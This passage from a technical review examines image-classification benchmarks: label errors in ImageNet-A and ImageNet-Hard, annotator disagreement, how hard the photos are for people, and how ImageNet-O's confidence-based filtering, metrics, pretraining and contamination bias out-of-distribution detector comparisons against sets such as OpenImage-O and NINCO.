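None of these replays included the last step of ImageNet-A's construction, in which graduate students checked every photo. To see how well that check had worked, Guo had a volunteer judge 200 of the released photos without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 and found 14 of those labels wrong, or 10%. The same person had missed four of 14 wrong labels on photos whose correct labels were known, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14%.

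That is about the same as ImageNet's 11.1%. It is higher than the 6.5% for the same 200 classes, but with so few photos the difference could be chance. The filter probably concentrated wrong labels, and the students then removed most of them. The check's main weakness is that the volunteer couldn't decide on 60 photos. The true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 labels are right, to 37%, if all are wrong.

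Li and colleagues' volunteers, who already knew the labels, removed only 127 of the 7,500 photos. Some of these showed objects from two classes, such as a lynx with chairs, and others didn't show the labelled object, such as a photo labelled "ambulance" with no ambulance in it. A careful check evidently finds far more problems than a quick check for obvious ones.

Wrong labels can't explain why a ResNet-50 fails on 98% of ImageNet-A, but they matter a lot for the best models. In Guo's tests, the best of 103 classifiers scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 photos. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always named the object correctly would score about 90%. ImageNet-A can therefore show little further improvement, and a model that gains another few points may only be matching wrong labels.

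ImageNet-Hard has a higher share of wrong labels, even though its builders also checked it by hand. Guo compared the roughly half of its images that come from ImageNet with the relabelling, and for 32% of them none of the accepted answers was correct. For images from the other sources, the volunteer put the share at 41%. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% for the whole set. These high shares fit the derivation above, because CLIP got about 97% of ordinary ImageNet photos right on at least one of 324 crops, which left few real errors alongside the wrong labels. The check was also less thorough, because the students saw only the images that one person had flagged.

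Correcting the labels changed scores less than these figures suggest. When Guo accepted only classes that people had found in the image, the best model's score on the ImageNet half rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Many of its answers that had counted as errors were now correct, but it lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

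Some photos are still hard for models after wrong labels are removed. Guo took the validation photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. On these, 36 models not used in the selection averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on photos with wrong labels. Guo then kept only the 444 photos for which both relabellings confirmed the label and found no other object. The same 36 models averaged 44% on those, compared with 79% on all the validation photos.

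### Photos and questions that people disagree about

Some labels are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong because people disagree about them. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite tends to keep language questions with low agreement among annotators. They caution that such a label need not be a mistake, since people often have good reasons to disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. But if two answers are both defensible, marking one wrong doesn't measure how well a model understands language, and comparisons between models then depend on the most disputed questions.

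Guo found the same tendency in VQA v2, a set of questions about photos with ten human answers each. In 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the people gave the official answer. Among the questions that all six of Guo's models got wrong, the share was 66%. In AdVQA, it was only 10.5%. AdVQA's builders collected questions that fooled a model, then removed those that annotators found invalid. So human checking can reverse the effect of a filter here too, though AdVQA's questions also came from a different source.

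### Difficulty for people

Human accuracy of about 90% on ImageNet-A suggests that most of the photos are easy for people, but accuracy doesn't measure effort. A person may recognise one photo at a glance and another only after several seconds.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) proposed minimum viewing time as a measure of difficulty. A photo flashes on a screen and the viewer names the object. Photos that viewers can recognise from a shorter flash count as easier. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers used photos from ImageNet and ObjectNet and flashes from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. The site adds that current datasets often show objects so clearly that both people and machines recognise them easily, which supports the complaint that ordinary test photos are too simple.

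Measuring how long people need to see ImageNet-A photos to recognize the objects in them would help explain why networks score so low. If a brief flash were enough, the low scores would reflect a weakness specific to the networks. If people needed several seconds, the photos would be hard for people too, and the networks would just be worse at hard photos.

Li and colleagues' human test suggests that many ImageNet-A photos are somewhat hard for people, and much harder for networks, even with the object in plain view. The team used 3,286 ImageNet-A photos, cropped so that the object filled about as much of the frame as in ImageNet, and dropped those whose crops a ResNet-50 could classify. Two trained annotators classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a random 600 correctly, while the best network scored 49.6% on the full set. Both annotators failed on 47 of the 600 photos, and exactly one failed on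 another 169. Networks also did worse on the photos that the annotators missed.

Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to propose what should count as easy, medium and hard, for example an object that is fully visible, 30 to 50% hidden or 70 to 90% hidden. An image generator then drew the pictures. Most models' answers followed the order from easy to hard 80 to 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this human-like, but they didn't measure how people performed on the images.

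The score is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy images right, 70% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and its results on different images are independent. Its answers will still fit the order 81% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that hiding an object or dimming the light makes images harder for models on average, as one would expect it to for people. It is much weaker evidence that people and models find the same individual photos hard.

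## ImageNet-O: photos chosen because a model was wrongly confident

On an ImageNet-O photo every class a classifier can name is wrong, so the best it can do is give its answer a low confidence. An out-of-distribution detector turns the classifier's output into a score and flags photos with a high score as unknown. The standard detector uses the maximum softmax probability with its sign reversed:

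$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

### Selecting on confidence

Earlier tests of this kind mixed ImageNet photos with textures, scenes or synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that such images differ from ImageNet photos in many ways besides their subject, and that some can be identified from simple local image statistics. They therefore took their candidates from the full ImageNet collection, excluding the ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet's builders had gathered both sets of photos in the same way, so the main difference should be what the photos show. For example, ImageNet-O includes photos of Tyrannosaurus rex, because ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but not for Tyrannosaurus rex.

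Hendrycks and colleagues also picked 200 ImageNet-1K classes to serve as the known ones, mostly everyday objects and foods. They ran a ResNet-50 on the candidates and kept those to which it gave a known class with high confidence. With $\tau$ for the cut-off, a photo survived if

$$\max_k p_k(x) \geq \tau$$

From these survivors they chose 2,000 clear photos by hand.

ImageNet-A's filter compared the network's answer with the correct label. ImageNet-O's photos have no correct label among the network's classes, so its filter used the network's confidence, the same measure the standard detector uses. The filter therefore selects photos that are hard for that detection method as well as for the network. A detector that used something other than confidence could do well on these photos, even if it ran on the same ResNet-50.

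### Scores at the level of chance

Hendrycks and colleagues mixed the 2,000 ImageNet-O photos with the 10,000 validation photos of the 200 known classes and ranked all 12,000 by the detector's score. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of photos so far that come from ImageNet-O, and recall is the share of all ImageNet-O photos found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision over all levels of recall.

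In a random ranking, about one photo in six is unknown at every point, so the AUPR is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. Chance is not the lowest possible score. If a detector ranked all $N$ known photos above all $n$ unknown ones, its AUPR would be approximately

$$1 - \frac{N}{n}\ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

which is 8.8% for ImageNet-O.

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
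| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 16.2% |
| VGG-19 | 16.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| DeiT-small | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

Several networks score slightly below chance, which is possible because the filter removed the unknown photos that a detector would have caught. Suppose the cut-off was 80% and the filter network gives less than 80% confidence to a quarter of known photos. Those 2,500 photos would then all get lower confidence than any photo in ImageNet-O. If the cut-off is above the network's median confidence on known photos, the network must rank most pairs of a known and an unknown photo in the wrong order.

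The retrained ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121 were not used in the filtering, so their scores show that overconfidence transfers between networks much as wrong answers do. Even DeiT-base, the best network in the study, scores only about a tenth of the way from chance to perfect.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried three other detection methods. Adding a network branch trained to estimate confidence lowered the AUPR to 14.3%. Training a ResNet-50 to also recognise rotated images left it at 16.2%. Using the largest raw class score, before softmax, raised or lowered the AUPR by a few tenths of a point. None of these methods checks whether the network's internal representation of a photo is unusual, and methods that do give very different results.

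### Is ImageNet-O easier than its AUPR suggests?

Pinto and colleagues argued that the low numbers come largely from how researchers calculate the score. They used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes, and varied the AUPR calculation by changing which photos counted as the target and repeating the ImageNet-O photos until there were as many of them as known photos.

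| Measure | Chance | BiT-R50x1 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR, unknown photos as target | 16.7% | 23.3% | 64.6% |
| AUPR, unknown photos as target, equal numbers | 50% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| AUPR, known photos as target | 83.3% | 90.2% | 97.9% |
| AUROC | 50% | 65.2% | 90.6% |

The gap between the two models ranges from 8 to 41 points, although neither model changed. Pinto and colleagues prefer the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it is the same in every version. It equals the probability that a random unknown photo gets a higher score than a random known one:

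$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{unknown}}) > s(x_{\text{known}})\big)$$

Repeating photos doesn't change this probability. Nor does swapping the target and reversing the score, since every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered.

The AUROC is easier to interpret here than the AUPR. The AUPR is useful to someone who has to check the flagged photos, but only if the mix of photos resembles the one they will face, and the ratio of one unknown photo to five known ones simply reflects the sizes of the two test sets. Still, the rise from 23.3% to 60.1% when switching from AUPR to AUROC doesn't show that ImageNet-O is easy, because chance also rises, from 16.7% to 50%. By any of these measures, BiT-R50x1, a variant of ResNet-50, does only moderately better than a random ranking.

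Pinto and colleagues concluded that, for the models they considered, ImageNet-O is easier to distinguish from ImageNet than people believe. The larger models' high AUROCs support this conclusion, but all the models in the main comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O's photos.

### Pretraining on the source of the test photos

Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against this kind of pretraining, warning that the test becomes trivial for models trained on the full collection. Such a model may have trained on the test photos, labeled with classes outside ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K removes those classes from the output, but the network may still represent their photos differently.

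When Pinto and colleagues also tested three models without the extra pretraining, AUROC fell from 85.7% to 62.6% for ConvNeXt-B, from 89.1% to 62.7% for ConvNeXt-L, and from 83.7% to 64.0% for Swin-B. The lower figures use maximum softmax probability instead of entropy, but that can't explain the drop, because Pinto and colleagues chose it as the measure that worked best for the models without the extra pretraining.

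"Trivial" was too strong a word, however. After pretraining on the full collection, Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an AUPR of only 21.9%, and BiT-R50x1, with similar pretraining, had 23.3%, so both were still far from solving the test.

Pretraining could also help because it produces better features, whether or not the model has seen the test photos. Unknown photos from another source can be used to check this. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built such a set, OpenImage-O, from 125,436 Flickr photos that other researchers had collected without a list of classes. For each photo, a classifier suggested the ten most likely ImageNet-1K classes, and at least two people independently judged whether the photo belonged to any of them. The set contains the 17,632 photos that they agreed were unknown. Although a classifier helped with the labelling, nobody selected photos based on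 its errors.

With maximum softmax probability as the score, four networks trained only on ImageNet-1K had an average AUROC of 59.6% on ImageNet-O and 84.4% on OpenImage-O. Two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K averaged 80.4% and 91.9%. The pretrained networks had about half the share of wrongly ordered pairs (100% minus AUROC) on both sets, with 20% instead of 40% on ImageNet-O and 8% instead of 16% on OpenImage-O. Better features could therefore account for most of the gain, even though the pretrained networks' lead of 21 points on ImageNet-O, compared with 7.5 on OpenImage-O, looks like an unfair advantage.

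A comparison with NINCO suggests otherwise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) presented NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked photos in 64 unknown classes. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-B's AUROC on NINCO from 81.1 to 87.9%, which removed 36% of the wrongly ordered pairs. In Pinto and colleagues' results, it removed 62% on ImageNet-O. Some of the extra gain on ImageNet-O may come from familiarity with its photos, though the comparison is less exact because the score changes from confidence to entropy.

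Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked whether the benefit was larger on NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K's, and found no substantial difference. Training on a class therefore doesn't seem to matter much in itself. Their test can't determine whether training on the same photos matters, because only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet.

The claim that ImageNet-O is easier than believed therefore holds for large pretrained models, but not for confidence-based detection with models trained only on ImageNet-1K, which is the use Hendrycks and colleagues recommended. Those models order 56 to 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

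Input size matters little on ImageNet-O compared with ImageNet-A. Preparing photos as recommended for BiT-R50x1 more than doubled the model's score on ImageNet-A, but raised its AUROC on ImageNet-O only from 65.2% to 67.0%. So small objects are probably not a major reason why ImageNet-O is hard.

### Detectors that use features

A ResNet-50's last layer computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes from a photo's 2,048 features, so it must discard some information. Two photos can therefore have the same class scores, and so the same confidence, even if their features differ greatly.

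Feature-based detectors use this information. One of them measures the Mahalanobis distance between a photo's features $h$ and the nearest class average $\mu_c$ in the training data:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where training photos vary little. Another detector, Residual, finds the main directions in which training photos vary and measures how much of a new photo's feature vector lies outside them. Wang and colleagues' method, ViM, treats this residual as the score of an extra "unknown" class and applies softmax to all the scores.

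The table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance. The figures are AUROCs.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-O, confidence | ImageNet-O, Mahalanobis | OpenImage-O, confidence | OpenImage-O, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | no | 56.1% | 80.2% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| BiT-S-R101x1 | no | 57.1% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 83.1% |
| RepVGG | no | 61.7% | 76.7% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
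| DeiT-base | no | 63.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| Swin-B | yes | 79.0% | 85.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 81.9% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Mahalanobis distance does worse on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O for every network, so the filtered photos are hard for it too. But its lead over confidence is much larger on ImageNet-O. With BiT-S, a ResNet-101 variant, it beats confidence by 23 points on ImageNet-O and trails it by one on OpenImage-O.

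This contrast arises partly because OpenImage-O leaves less room for improvement. For the three transformers, Mahalanobis distance removes about the same share of wrongly ordered pairs on both sets. For the three convolutional networks, it removes 39 to 55% of those pairs on ImageNet-O but at most 32% on OpenImage-O. The filter's bias against confidence therefore seems strongest for networks that resemble the filter model.

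The confidence scores alone show the same kind of bias. The four networks without extra pretraining are within about one point of each other on OpenImage-O, where DeiT-base is last. On ImageNet-O, DeiT-base is first, and the two ResNet variants are 4.5 to 7.5 points behind RepVGG and DeiT-base. This comparison is cleaner than most available for ImageNet-A because the networks perform almost equally well on the same task with unfiltered photos and have similar ImageNet accuracy (80.5 to 82.0%).

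Feature-based detectors can also have a large lead on unfiltered photos. With BiT-S, Mahalanobis distance beat confidence by 17.5 points on a set of texture photos that nobody had filtered with a model. But unusual features probably don't explain why the lead is larger on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, at least for BiT-S. Wang and colleagues measured an average residual of 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 5.04 on OpenImage-O, compared with 8.16 on the textures. The Residual detector accordingly did about equally well on the first two, with AUROCs of 81.6% and 80.6%, while the AUROC for confidence was 27 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O. One would expect this pattern if the filter had picked photos with features typical of unknown objects but unusually high confidence.

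Wang and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O is easy to "hack". With the BiT-S model, the best of nine detectors beat the average by 14.4 points on ImageNet-O and by 5.6 on OpenImage-O. The researchers attribute such gaps to a narrow range of subjects in the test set, but a filter that puts all detectors that rely on class scores at a disadvantage would also produce a gap.

The bias affects claims about new methods, including ViM. With BiT-S, ViM's AUROC averaged 13.7 points higher than confidence's across four test sets. Almost half of this lead came from ImageNet-O, and on the other three sets the average lead is 9.3 points.

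### Known objects among the unknown photos

ImageNet-O also contains photos that should not count as unknown because they show an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random photos from each of a dozen test sets and left out the unclear cases. They found such objects in 20.2% of the remaining ImageNet-O photos, compared with 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O.

Some of these photos come from classes that overlap in meaning, such as pickles in the full ImageNet collection and cucumbers in ImageNet-1K. Others have a known object in the background. A filter that keeps confident predictions should favour both kinds, because the network may be correctly recognising something it was trained on. Known objects are even more common in four other test sets drawn from the same collection, at between 32 and 53%, so the selection by hand probably removed many of them from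 ImageNet-O.

These photos penalise better classifiers. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as a failure to detect an unknown photo. A ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pole, had low confidence and got credit for a correct detection.

They also limit the score that a detector can reach for the right reasons. If a fifth of the supposedly unknown photos look just like known ones to an otherwise perfect detector, it will order all the pairs with truly unknown photos correctly and half of the others. Its AUROC will be about

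$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

The best results are already at this level. ViT-L/16 reached 90.6% in the tests by Pinto and colleagues, and 92.4% with larger inputs. To exceed 90% by much, a detector has to rate photos that contain known objects as more anomalous than ordinary photos of those objects. That may be reasonable when the object is far in the background, but a higher score is no longer clearly an improvement.

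Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from Species, a set of wildlife photos. The share of unknown photos that a vision transformer accepted as known then fell by 25.6 percentage points when the detector used the model's confidence, and by 33.2 when it used Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based method. On ImageNet-O, contamination may therefore partly offset the advantage that the filter gives to feature-based detectors.

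### Results on a clean set

NINCO avoids this problem because Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every photo themselves. They chose its classes to be challenging, but kept or removed each photo based on what it showed, regardless of any model's confidence.

On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance had a lower AUROC than confidence with both BiT-S (71.2% against 80.1%) and a ResNet-50 (almost six points lower). On ImageNet-O, Wang and colleagues found it 23 points ahead of confidence with the same network design and training set as BiT-S. Someone who chose a detector for a ResNet by its ImageNet-O score could therefore pick the worse one for other unknown photos.

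Features are still useful on NINCO. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts how far the photo is from the average of all training photos, so that features unusual for every class count for less. It beat confidence by 2 to 10 points with all 26 models that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this way. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance did best, with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scoring 95.0% compared with 87.2% for confidence. The ImageNet-O results therefore correctly suggest that confidence misses useful information, but they overstate how much this matters for ResNets.

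A detector that scores well on hard photographs may still accept blank images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, which a faulty camera might produce. Both kinds of Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several of these tests with at least 21 of the 26 models. With a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image as a known object, while confidence accepted none.

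Researchers still use ImageNet-O, though they now have several alternatives. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a valuable benchmark, alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 photos from 637 classes.
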